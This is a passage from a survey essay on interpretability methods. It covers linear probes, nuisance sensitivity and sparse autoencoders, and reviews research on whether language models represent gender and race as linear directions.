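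This result also casts doubt on amnesic probing. Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use an attribute, then removed that attribute using Elazar and colleagues' method. When the attribute was correlated with the classifier's task, accuracy fell anyway, because the procedure also removed information that the task needed. They found this in tweets labelled by the author's gender and in others labelled by race. A researcher who saw only the fall in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender or race. Elazar and colleagues had tried to guard against this by giving the removed labels back to the model and checking whether it recovered. It did for most properties, but not for the grammatical relations between words.

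A linear probe can also fail to detect information that is still present. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) applied a linear erasure method to BERT's vectors for words with a masculine or feminine slant, such as "captain" and "lipstick". A linear probe's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 48.7%, which is no better than chance. But words with the same slant still tended to be neighbours, and the correlation between a word's slant and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.64 to 0.60.

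### Surgeons, nurses and pronouns

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can pick up a nuisance variable, but their proof doesn't establish how much this happens in current models or whether equally accurate probes differ. Klein measured both in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B.

One of the four tests used Bias in Bios, a dataset of online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019 to study gender bias in occupation classification. The target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. In the original data, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. Klein resampled the training biographies so that 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women.

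For each test Klein built 70 linear scores, or extractors, using three methods (among them difference of means and logistic regression) at seven depths in the model. To see what each extractor responded to, Klein then had a language model edit the biographies. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names, and left everything else alone. Two language models checked the edits and both accepted 93% of them. The measure of nuisance sensitivity was

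average change in score after the edit ÷ gap between the average scores of the two classes

A value of 0 means the edits caused no overall shift, and a value of 1 means that changing a person's gender moved the occupation score as far as changing the occupation would. In the arithmetic example, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the value is α.

The other tests used restaurant and product reviews. The table shows how many extractors were statistically as accurate as the best one, to within 0.01 AUROC, and the range of their nuisance sensitivity.

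| Target | Nuisance | Qwen: extractors as accurate as the best | Qwen: nuisance sensitivity | Gemma: extractors as accurate as the best | Gemma: nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
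| Negative product review | Negation words | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

Almost all the extractors for Qwen were equally good at telling surgeons from nurses in the biographies, with an AUROC close to 1. But changing only the person's gender moved the score by less than a tenth of the distance between the occupations for some extractors, and by more than two fifths for others. The problem was worse in the restaurant reviews, where rewriting what a reviewer said about the food moved some extractors' scores for service most of the way to the opposite verdict. Accuracy did not reliably predict how sensitive an extractor was to these irrelevant changes. Its rank correlation with this nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the tests.

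The product reviews help explain where the sensitivity comes from. Words such as "not" are ordinarily more common in negative reviews, while "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative ones. Klein made both kinds of word equally correlated with negative opinion in the training data. The extractors then became more sensitive to the first-person words than to the negations, having learned a connection that existed only in Klein's constructed data.

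When Klein trained the extractors on data without the correlation, most of the effect disappeared. In the biographies and both sets of product reviews, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero. It fell less in the restaurant reviews, where it still reached 0.28 for some Qwen extractors. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. For Qwen, a restaurant review's service score still typically changed by 0.25, up or down. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically changed it by 0.06, although those edits were smaller.

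An easier option for researchers who can't rebalance their data is to choose the extractor that best separates the cases that go against the correlation, here male nurses and female surgeons. For the biographies in Qwen, this reduced nuisance sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered AUROC by 0.001. Adding extractors from which Klein had first removed the gender directions reduced the sensitivity to 0.03. The method requires labels for the nuisance, so it can only protect against one that researchers have already thought of.

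The study's main weakness is the edits. One of the two judges for the biographies was the model that had made the edits, and the judges accepted 18% of test biographies in which Klein had deliberately mixed masculine and feminine words. These flaws probably matter little for the main result, because the range for Qwen was almost the same, 0.09 to 0.41, when Klein included every edit. The study also covers only linear scores in two fairly small models, and it measures what in a text changes a score, not what the model does with the information.

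Gender was the nuisance attribute in this experiment, so the experiment does not directly show that gender probes absorb occupation. That is still a reasonable inference, because gender and occupation are correlated and the result by Kumar and colleagues applies whichever attribute is the target. A researcher could test it by rewriting a male surgeon's biography as a male nurse's and checking whether the gender score changes. Testing a party probe would require similar edits to topic, region and style.

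Such edits may be hard to make. Klein also tested online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance, and used fixed rules to replace the groups, such as changing "gay" to "straight". Both judges accepted only 13% of these edits, mainly because changing the group often changed the claim made in the comment. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple has a quite different meaning if the couple is straight.

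### What the labels and prompts contribute

A probe can also be accurate because its labels are easy to predict. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) compares linear classifiers for many identity groups with small neural networks, which can also find curved boundaries, to test whether the linear classifiers are good enough. The comparison covers eight datasets and a wide range of language models.

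They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, as with AUROC, but random guessing gets roughly the share of texts that have the label, rather than 0.5. If 5% of texts mention a group, random guessing gets about 0.05.

The linear classifiers scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on gender in Bias in Bios, depending on the family of models. On SBIC, a dataset of posts annotated for hate speech, they averaged only 0.08 to 0.31 across the groups, though those scores may still be well above chance for rare groups. Neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, did slightly worse than the linear classifiers both on SBIC and across all the tests, so curved boundaries do not explain the difference between the two datasets.

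The labelling rules are a more likely explanation. Bias in Bios assigns gender by the pronouns in the biography, so a classifier only has to detect whether the text says "he" or "she", which is much easier than working out someone's gender from what they write. The classifier's accuracy also can't distinguish between the philosophical accounts of gender, because for most people in such a dataset the pronoun, the sex, the identity and the way others treat them all match.

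In SBIC, annotators labelled a group only if they thought the post targeted it. Jigsaw, another dataset of online comments, labels every mention of a group. A friendly comment about Muslims would get a "Muslim" label in Jigsaw but not in SBIC. A third dataset, TwitterAAE, labels a dialect, African American English, rather than race. Classifiers trained on these datasets could all be called "race" or "religion" probes, but they learn to predict different things.

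Schröder and colleagues found that some groups were easy to detect in one dataset and hard in another, with no consistent pattern. They suspect that the labelling rules affect the results more than anything else does. When they trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, neural networks trained on SBIC usually did worse than linear classifiers, which suggests that the networks had learned quirks of SBIC's labels. Networks trained on Jigsaw, which has at least ten times as much training data, usually did better than linear classifiers. Inconsistent annotation and weak representations in the models could also explain the results, and this experiment can't fully separate their effects from those of the labelling rules.

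Instead of using labelled texts, some researchers write pairs of contrasting prompts and subtract one side's average activations from the other's. The resulting direction depends on how the prompts are worded. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model represents a prompt as an evaluation. Noël paired six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped all 36 combinations around identical tasks.

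Two directions built from the same wording on different tasks pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, which means they were about 68 degrees apart. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of evaluation. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between size and score was positive for 21 of the wordings and negative for 15.

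Noël also made directions that carried no information about evaluation, by randomly shuffling the labels within each pair of prompts. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that another researcher had published for the real ones. One reason is that the test texts were easy to tell apart by their words alone. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993.

Models may still have a sense of being evaluated, and Noël does not claim otherwise. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would usually have a similarity near zero, so 0.37 suggests that the wordings have something in common. Averaging over many wordings may reveal what they share. Noël did not test social categories, but the same method would work with prompts that tell a model to answer as a Republican or as a Democrat. "You are a Republican senator" and "You usually vote Republican"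 might well produce different directions, since they describe different ways of being a Republican.

### Can unsupervised features avoid the problem?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to avoid imposing the researcher's categories because they learn their features without labels or contrasting prompts. If an SAE trained on ordinary text contained a feature for women or for Republicans, this might suggest that the category was already in the model.

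Li and colleagues show that unsupervised learning cannot recover the individual factors behind a set of texts if those factors follow a normal distribution in which every direction is alike. Any rotation of the factors fits the data equally well, so a learned dimension may be an arbitrary mixture of, say, ideology and topic. This proof does not apply directly to SAEs, because they are trained to use few active features, and a rotation generally makes more features active. But training for few active features causes other difficulties.

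In a well-known effect called feature splitting, a single feature in a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) can become several in a larger one. In one early case, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger SAE, one of them for digits. A feature for politicians could split in the same way into Republicans and Democrats, or into senators and governors, so whether party appeared at all would depend partly on the SAE's size.

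Another difficulty is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. An SAE may have a feature that is active on words beginning with S but not on "short", because it has a separate feature for "short" whose direction already includes the information about the first letter. Training favors activating fewer features, so the SAE uses one instead of two. Similarly, a feature for Republicans could be inactive on texts about a very famous Republican who has a feature of their own. Someone who looked only at the texts on which the general feature was active would not notice that it missed these.

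Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs of different sizes approach one correct list of features, meaning a list that is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be broken down further. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

To test whether a smaller sparse autoencoder (SAE) had captured everything, researchers moved features into it from a larger one. If a feature repeated what the smaller SAE already had, adding it made the reconstruction of the model's activations worse, because the same information then counted twice. If the feature was new, the reconstruction usually improved. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, which had therefore missed some information entirely.

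To test whether features could be broken down, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and asked to pick the original feature out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the breakdown was far from complete.

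The preference for sparsity also produces combined features. Leask and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one can learn nine combinations and use only one. Similarly, one SAE might have separate features for women and for Black people, while another had a feature for Black women. Neither dictionary would show whether gender and race are separate in the model, because the difference could come from the size of the dictionary.

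Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for detecting or steering something, but it means giving up the claim that the SAE has discovered the model's own categories.

A more ambitious reply is to return to individual neurons, the single units inside a model's layers, which don't depend on the size of a second network. Researchers had largely abandoned them because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but recent work has made them look more promising. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. He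 estimated that about 90% of those in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If these results hold up more widely, they answer the objection that the units depend on the researcher's choice of dictionary. Nuisances would still be a problem, because party is closely related to opinion, and gender to occupation. For example, a neuron could respond mainly to the way Republican politicians talk, and a researcher could wrongly describe it as detecting party membership.

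The same is true of the names that people or language models give to SAE features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that a description can predict very well when a feature will be active without identifying what it represents. They add that automatic descriptions can score highly even on random structure. Klein did not test SAE features, but a researcher could use the same edits to test a supposed gender feature, by changing the occupation in a biography and checking whether the feature's activation changes.

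What such tests can show depends on the texts. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even a method with a mathematical guarantee will recover the combination rather than sentiment alone. Party and opinions are similarly closely linked in congressional tweets, so these tweets can hardly show which of the two a direction follows. Tweets by ordinary voters could, but only if the researcher knew each author's party and opinions.

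## Is gender a direction in language models?

Many methods for finding gender in language models come from one paper about word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word the same way in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers that a program called word2vec had learned from Google News articles. They wanted to reduce stereotypes in these vectors, such as a link between "woman" and "homemaker", so they first had to work out how the vectors represented gender.

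### From word pairs to a direction

They began with ten pairs of words: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. If the words in each pair differed only in gender, all ten differences would be the same vector. They aren't, partly because some words have other uses, as in "man the station". To find what the differences had in common, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted each pair's midpoint m from both of its words:

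m = (she + he) / 2

she − m = (she − he) / 2

he − m = −(she − he) / 2

They then applied principal component analysis to the results. One component explained most of the variation, far more than any component did for random vectors, and they called it the gender direction.

The binary comes from the choice of pairs. Each pair has one feminine and one masculine word. Subtracting their midpoint removes anything the two words share, such as referring to a person, and puts them at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. The analysis finds the line that best fits these points, and every other word then gets a position on that line. "Shoes" could score near zero because it has nothing to do with gender, "parent" because it covers both women and men, and "nonbinary" because it refers to something other than either, so the score would not distinguish these cases.

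Bolukbasi and colleagues defined their method for sets of any size, not only pairs, and a set of three words can give a different main direction. Suppose that "she" is at (1, 2), "he" is at (−1, 2) and "they" is at (0, 5). With only "she" and "he", the midpoint is (0, 2). Subtracting it leaves the words at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the main direction runs between masculine and feminine. Adding "they" moves the average to (0, 3), and subtracting that leaves the words at (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 2). They now vary most along (0, 1), which separates "they" from the other two. This invented example shows that the choice of words can determine whether the main direction separates masculine from feminine.

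Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked their pairs against people's ideas of gender. They asked American crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". They then classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. Using she/he, they classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones correctly, compared with 75% and 87% using Mary/John. The pairs capture something people recognise as gender, but they don't separate a word's meaning from the stereotypes attached to it.

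A direction can also put two words in the right order without zero marking the boundary between masculine and feminine. The word "male" was on the feminine side of zero, though not as far along as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" may be responsible.

### First names and occupations

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied the same method to four language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. In these models a word's activation depends on the sentence around it, so they averaged each word's activation over 6,000 sentences based on Wikipedia. They left out the pair Mary and John because they wanted to test the direction on first names. With the other nine pairs, the first component explained 32% to 42% of the variation, depending on the model.

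The test used 470 first names, each labelled female if more than half of the people with that name in US Social Security records were female. Classifiers then predicted this label, either from the name's whole activation or only from its score along the gender direction. For Llama, logistic regression was right 75.5% of the time with the whole activation and 75.2% with the single score. For OLMo and Phi, the single score gave more accurate predictions, probably because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only about 330 training names learns many accidental patterns. One direction therefore seems to contain most of the information that a linear classifier can use to predict the label for these names.

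In Mistral, by contrast, the first two components both stood out, and An and colleagues suggest that the two together capture gender better than one. Accuracy fell from 74.0% with the whole activation to 67.8% with the first component alone, which fits this suggestion. But they tested the pair by averaging the two components, which only gives another single direction. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the average could equally well have been half the difference. Giving a classifier both scores separately would better test whether gender in Mistral needs two dimensions.

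An and colleagues then tested whether a person's occupation changes where their name falls along the direction. They used prompts such as "Dakota is a nurse. Is Dakota male or female?" and compared the name's activations before and after the occupation. In all four models, names moved towards the feminine end after mostly female occupations and towards the masculine end after mostly male ones. This could be a stereotype, but it could also be a sensible guess, since being a nurse is some evidence that Dakota is a woman.

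The direction was also related to gender bias in the models' answers. An and colleagues put each name into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and asked the models to identify the occupation. Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. To predict such biases from the direction, the researchers measured how closely a name's score followed the probability of the right occupation. Across occupations, this measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the bias in Llama's answers and 0.76 with the bias in Mistral's. It missed some biases, such as those for nurses and journalists, and wrongly predicted others, such as one for physicians. Because the researchers didn't change the activations, these correlations can't show that the direction caused the biases.

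*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a direct intervention on Llama-2-7B using mean matching, a method based on the average activations for each gender. Afterwards, the model rated words of the target gender as more likely to come next than words of the original gender in 81.4% of cases. But the intervention did not remove the information about the original gender, which a new probe could recover 93.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the intervention.

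Steering a model towards one gender doesn't always make it favour that gender. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) describes a search model that ranked male and female versions of documents differently. Steering its input vectors towards either gender reduced the difference.

### Different things called gender

Researchers use the word "gender" for several things that a direction might represent:

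- grammatical gender, a class of nouns that affects the form of other words, as in German, where the word for a stork is masculine whatever the bird's sex;
- pronouns, such as "she", "he" and "they";
- lexical gender, which is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother";
- a referent's gender, meaning the gender of the person a text is about;
- stereotypes, such as the association of nursing with women; and
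- a writer's style.

Stańczak (2023) notes in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* that language technology researchers commonly define gender as grammatical, lexical or referential, and often treat it as binary as a result. Pronouns are only a rough guide to a person's gender identity. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* that some nonbinary people (whose gender identity is not simply that of a man or a woman) use "he" or "she", and some people use several sets of pronouns.

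In a sentence such as "My mother said she was tired", the pronoun, the meaning of "mother" and the referent's gender all agree. They are easier to separate in Dutch, where many occupation names have an unmarked form that can refer to anyone but was historically masculine. Some also have a feminine form with a suffix.

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a small BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books and saved copies during training. For each copy, they trained a linear classifier to tell feminine words from masculine ones, using 60 pairs such as "vrouw" (woman) and "man". Accuracy started near 50%, passed 68% by the end of the second pass through the books, and levelled off just above 92% after about 20 passes. They used the classifier's direction to score occupation words in 5,148 short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is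 a plumber).

Klein and colleagues report how often the score matched the gender of the sentence's subject. It did so in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it. The effect of the subject is easier to see if their figures are converted into the share of occupation words that scored as feminine:

| Occupation word | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
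| Mostly male occupation, unmarked form | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female occupation, unmarked form | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male occupation, feminine suffix | not tested | 83% |
| Mostly female occupation, feminine suffix | not tested | 97% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference. The occupation and the suffix mattered much more.

Klein and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to use explicit gender cues, but their method could have missed cases where it does use them. Their classifier learned to recognise gender in the meaning or form of a word, and the same direction may not also record the gender of the person the word refers to. The model could store the subject's gender in another direction, or only at the word "vrouw". They also counted only which side of zero a word was on, and their scoring formula leaves out the constant that the classifier used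 to place its boundary, so they could have missed a smaller movement towards the feminine side. The model was also small and trained on little data, so a larger one might behave differently.

They also found that gender was spread over many of the activation's 768 numbers. A classifier using only the best single number was over 77% accurate, but removing that number hardly affected the classifier that used all 768. This is compatible with a single gender direction, since a direction normally combines many numbers.

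### Gender across languages

If models represent a referent's gender separately from the grammar of a particular language, a direction found in one language should also work in others. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) tested this in multilingual BERT with online biographies in English, French and Spanish. The gender labels came from names and pronouns, so they reflected how the biographies presented each person's gender.

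A gender classifier trained on English biographies was 96.0% accurate on French ones, compared with 97.5% for one trained on French. On Spanish biographies it was 84.0% accurate, compared with 86.0% for one trained on Spanish. Gonen and colleagues then removed gender information as Elazar and colleagues did in amnesic probing, deleting 100 directions, one after another, in each language. Removing the English directions reduced accuracy on English from 99.3% to 53.7%, the same as always guessing the more common gender. Removing the French directions reduced it only to 97.6%, and removing the Spanish ones only to 98.1%.

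These results are consistent because a classifier needs only one good direction to work in another language, while removing gender requires finding every direction that still predicts it. The first English and French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, the second ones 0.60 and the third ones 0.45, but the average absolute similarity across all pairs was only 0.04. The languages shared a few strong gender directions, and each had weaker ones of its own. The shared directions might represent the referent's gender and the others might reflect grammar or vocabulary, but the experiment didn't test what any of them represented.

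Earlier work on word vectors tried to separate grammatical gender from gender in a word's meaning. Klein and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found a grammatical direction using nouns for things such as tables, and a semantic direction using words such as "man" and "woman". Masculine and feminine occupation words were equally far from zero along the grammatical direction, but the feminine words were further from zero along the semantic one. A researcher who used a single direction for a language with grammatical gender could easily mistake a grammatical effect for a social one.

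### One accurate classifier, several styles

A writer's gender raises a different problem, because people of the same gender don't all write alike. In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) collected about 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 people in the United States and inferred each person's gender from their first name. They trained a logistic-regression classifier on how often each person used the 10,000 most common words. It predicted gender with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 56% for always guessing "male". The classifier's weights also define a direction, in a space with one dimension per word.

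Next, they sorted the writers into 20 clusters by their choice of words, without using gender. Of the 17 clusters large enough to report, 14 were at least 60% male or 60% female, but clusters dominated by the same gender could differ a great deal. Women overall used slightly fewer dictionary words than men (74.2 per hundred words against 74.9), but the cluster with the highest share of women, 90%, used 75.6. Men swore more than women overall, but people in four mostly male clusters swore less than the average woman. Two of these clusters were about sport and politics, and the other two seemed to involve work in technology and marketing.

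The classifier's score was also related to the gender makeup of people's social networks. The average network was 77% female among the tenth of women whose language it rated most feminine, and 40% female among the tenth it rated least feminine. Bamman and colleagues argue that people use gendered language to position themselves towards an audience, so a low score for a woman isn't just an error. Their evidence is correlational, and shared interests could explain both the language and the friendships.

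The researchers chose to use 20 clusters, and another number would have given different groups. That choice doesn't affect the general point that a direction can predict gender accurately by adding up clues from several styles, even if few people write in all of them. Bamman and colleagues studied word counts, not activations, but the same could be true of a probe. Steering along such a direction might produce an average "female style" that hardly any woman uses.

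The labels in these experiments therefore record different things. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also illustrates this, building a gender direction from ChatGPT-written sentences that contain both explicit gender markers and stereotyped traits.

| Study | What the gender label records |
|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Pronouns and lexical gender, plus one pair of first names |
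| An and colleagues | Pronouns and lexical gender to find the direction, official records of first names to test it |
| Klein and colleagues | Lexical gender to find the direction, the subject's gender to test it |
| Gonen and colleagues | A referent's gender, inferred from names and pronouns |
| *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* | Explicit gender markers, mixed with stereotypes |
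| Bamman and colleagues | A writer's gender, inferred from a first name |

### Nonbinary and transgender people

All the labels in the table have two values. Devinney and colleagues surveyed 176 papers on gender bias in language technology and found that over 93% treated gender as binary. Some researchers, including An and colleagues and Gonen and colleagues, describe this as a limitation of their data. *EquiSteer* (2026), which concerns image generators, presents it as a fact, building its directions from male and female prompts on the grounds that "gender is binary". Whether two values are enough depends on the account of gender. Byrne's definition of a woman as an adult human female has an obvious male counterpart, while accounts based on identity leave room for more categories.

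Part of the difficulty with other gender categories is a lack of data. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found over 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and only about 4,500 of "xe", one of the newer pronouns known as neopronouns. Most of those 4,500 referred to an organisation called Xe. In word vectors trained on this text, "xe" was close to acronyms, and "ze", another neopronoun, was close to fragments of Polish. "Doctor" had a similarity of 0.81 with "man", 0.79 with "woman" and 0.04 with "nonbinary". If "nonbinary" fell near the middle of a gender direction in such vectors, the reason could be that the training text contained too few examples of the word for its vector to reflect its meaning.

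Dev and colleagues also tested whether BERT could choose the right pronoun after a sentence such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment". It was correct 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she" and 52% for "they", but never for "xe" or "ze", which were missing from its vocabulary. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that newer models often split neopronouns into fragments, and that models scored below 10% on them in MISGENDERED, an earlier benchmark. These results come from older models and measure how they use pronouns, not how they represent anyone's identity.

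In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for neurons that were more active for one category of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) than for the other two. They used sentences that other language models had generated for each category. On their larger dataset, most of these neurons were in the first three layers. They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms while switching off the neurons for the other two. This gave more precise control than two existing methods.

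The early layers are a plausible place to find neurons that recognise individual words, and every sentence in the larger dataset contained a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun. "Neutral" therefore means wording such as "they" or "firefighter", which can refer to a nonbinary person or to someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. You and colleagues assigned each neuron to at most one category, so their method could not show whether some neurons serve two categories. Three categories avoid the binary, but the researchers still chose them in advance. Dev and colleagues warn that a single third category would also hide differences among nonbinary people.

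### An audit based on Butler's theory

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) starts from a theory of gender instead of a list of word pairs. The philosopher Judith Butler argues that gender is performative, meaning that people create it through repeated acts, including speech, and that the link between gender and sex is also socially produced. The paper draws three requirements from Butler's theory. A model should not equate gender with sex, it should have meaningful representations of all terms for gender identities, and it should not associate any of them with harmful stereotypes.

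They tested 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, with 60 million to 70 billion parameters. For the first requirement, they measured the probability of endings to sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is". The sentences covered ten sex characteristics, and the endings were "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". For the second, they compared these endings with 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen". For the third, they completed sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with the names of 110 illnesses.

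The most likely gender term was always "a man" or "a woman". In the largest Llama and Mistral models, it matched the sex characteristic in all ten sentences. Hafner and colleagues also scored how much more likely the conventional pairings of sex and gender were than the others. The score was positive for every model and rose with size, from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models. Some gender terms were less likely than the unrelated nouns, even though those nouns produced nonsense such as "The person who has testosterone is windscreen". In Mixtral, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

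The score partly reflects how common the words are, since "a man" is more likely than "genderfluid" after almost any beginning. A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the ending fixed and changing only the sex characteristic. "A man" was usually more likely after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models. These models therefore link sex and gender, but whether that is a fault depends on the theory of gender. For Butler, the link reinforces a social norm, while on Byrne's account it correctly reflects what women and men are. A model that predicts text well would learn the link in either case, because most writers make it. The audit measured only word probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the models represent sex and gender along the same direction.

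In the illness test, terms such as "nonbinary" and "transgender" raised the probability of mental illnesses relative to physical ones, compared with "a man". Hafner and colleagues see this as a portrayal of these identities as disorders, and warn that doctors who relied on such models could make wrong diagnoses. Prejudice in the training data could produce this pattern, but so could frequent discussion of transgender people's mental health, including by transgender people themselves. Researchers would need to examine the texts from which the models learned the association to distinguish between these explanations.

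## Is race a direction in language models?

English marks gender with pronouns but has no equivalent for race, so researchers who want a text to be about a Black or a white person have to indicate race another way. They may state it, choose a name, write in a dialect, or mention something that correlates with race, such as a country or a college. Any of these methods can yield a direction that researchers then call "race".

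### Names, labels, dialects and other stand-ins

The use of names to signal race goes back to a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers similar résumés under names typical of Black or white Americans. If only the name changes, any consistent difference in a model's answers must come from the name. But a name can also suggest someone's class, age or religion, so race is only one possible explanation for the difference.

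Stating a person's race avoids this problem but creates others. One is that "black" and "white" are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) describes a test in which a model chose one of these two words to pair with negative words. An unbiased model would choose each about half the time. A base model chose "black" 64.1% of the time, and a version trained to follow human preferences chose it 91.4% of the time. When the prompts included racially associated names, the figure for trained models was 38.5%. The paper's explanation is that training made the model treat the ambiguous words as colours, so its safeguards against racial bias did not apply.

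Suggesting race through names and stating it outright can bias a model in opposite directions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked Google's small Gemma 2B model whether universities should admit invented applicants. When names suggested the applicants' race, the model admitted 62% of white applicants and between 50% and 58% of Asian, Black and Latino applicants. When the prompt stated their race instead, it admitted 19% of white applicants and between 57% and 71% of the other groups.

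Dialect is a less exact proxy for race, since many Black Americans don't speak African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) builds a "dialect direction" from 7,000 pairs of sentences in that dialect and in Standard American English. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* uses similar pairs but calls the result a race vector. To check this vector, the researchers built a second one from texts that people had written either as themselves or as someone of another race. Across four models, the two vectors had cosine similarities between 0.58 and 0.84, far higher than unrelated vectors would usually have.

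They then asked the models to judge invented defendants based only on something each defendant had said. Steering with either vector shifted the conviction rate in the same direction, but the two corresponding changes to the prompt did not. In Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, switching the defendant's words to African American English raised the conviction rate by 2.9 percentage points, while describing the defendant as Black instead of white lowered it by 14.7 points.

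The similarity of the vectors suggests that these models represent dialect and racial identity in partly similar ways. But the method gives more weight to texts that the model strongly associates with one race, so both vectors may reflect the model's associations about how Black people write, which could be stereotypes. The paper reports many sentences that a model associated with a different group from the one given in the dataset.

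Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained separate probes on medical notes that stated a patient's race and on notes that mentioned only a language or country. They looked at which words each probe's directions would make a model more likely to produce. For white patients, the directions from the language and country notes made words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely, because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in these notes. For Black patients, the words included "Haiti" and "Caribbean". The neurons most closely aligned with the two kinds of probe overlapped only partly.

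Models also differ in the race they infer from such clues. When Hu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to infer patients' race, it classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made only 36 errors, and most of them were also white patients classified as Asian. Mistral-7B's most common error was classifying white patients as Black.

The closest stand-in for race depends partly on whether race is a matter of ancestry, treatment by others or something else. None of the stand-ins includes a person's appearance, which other people often use to judge someone's race.

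### Mortgage applications with different names

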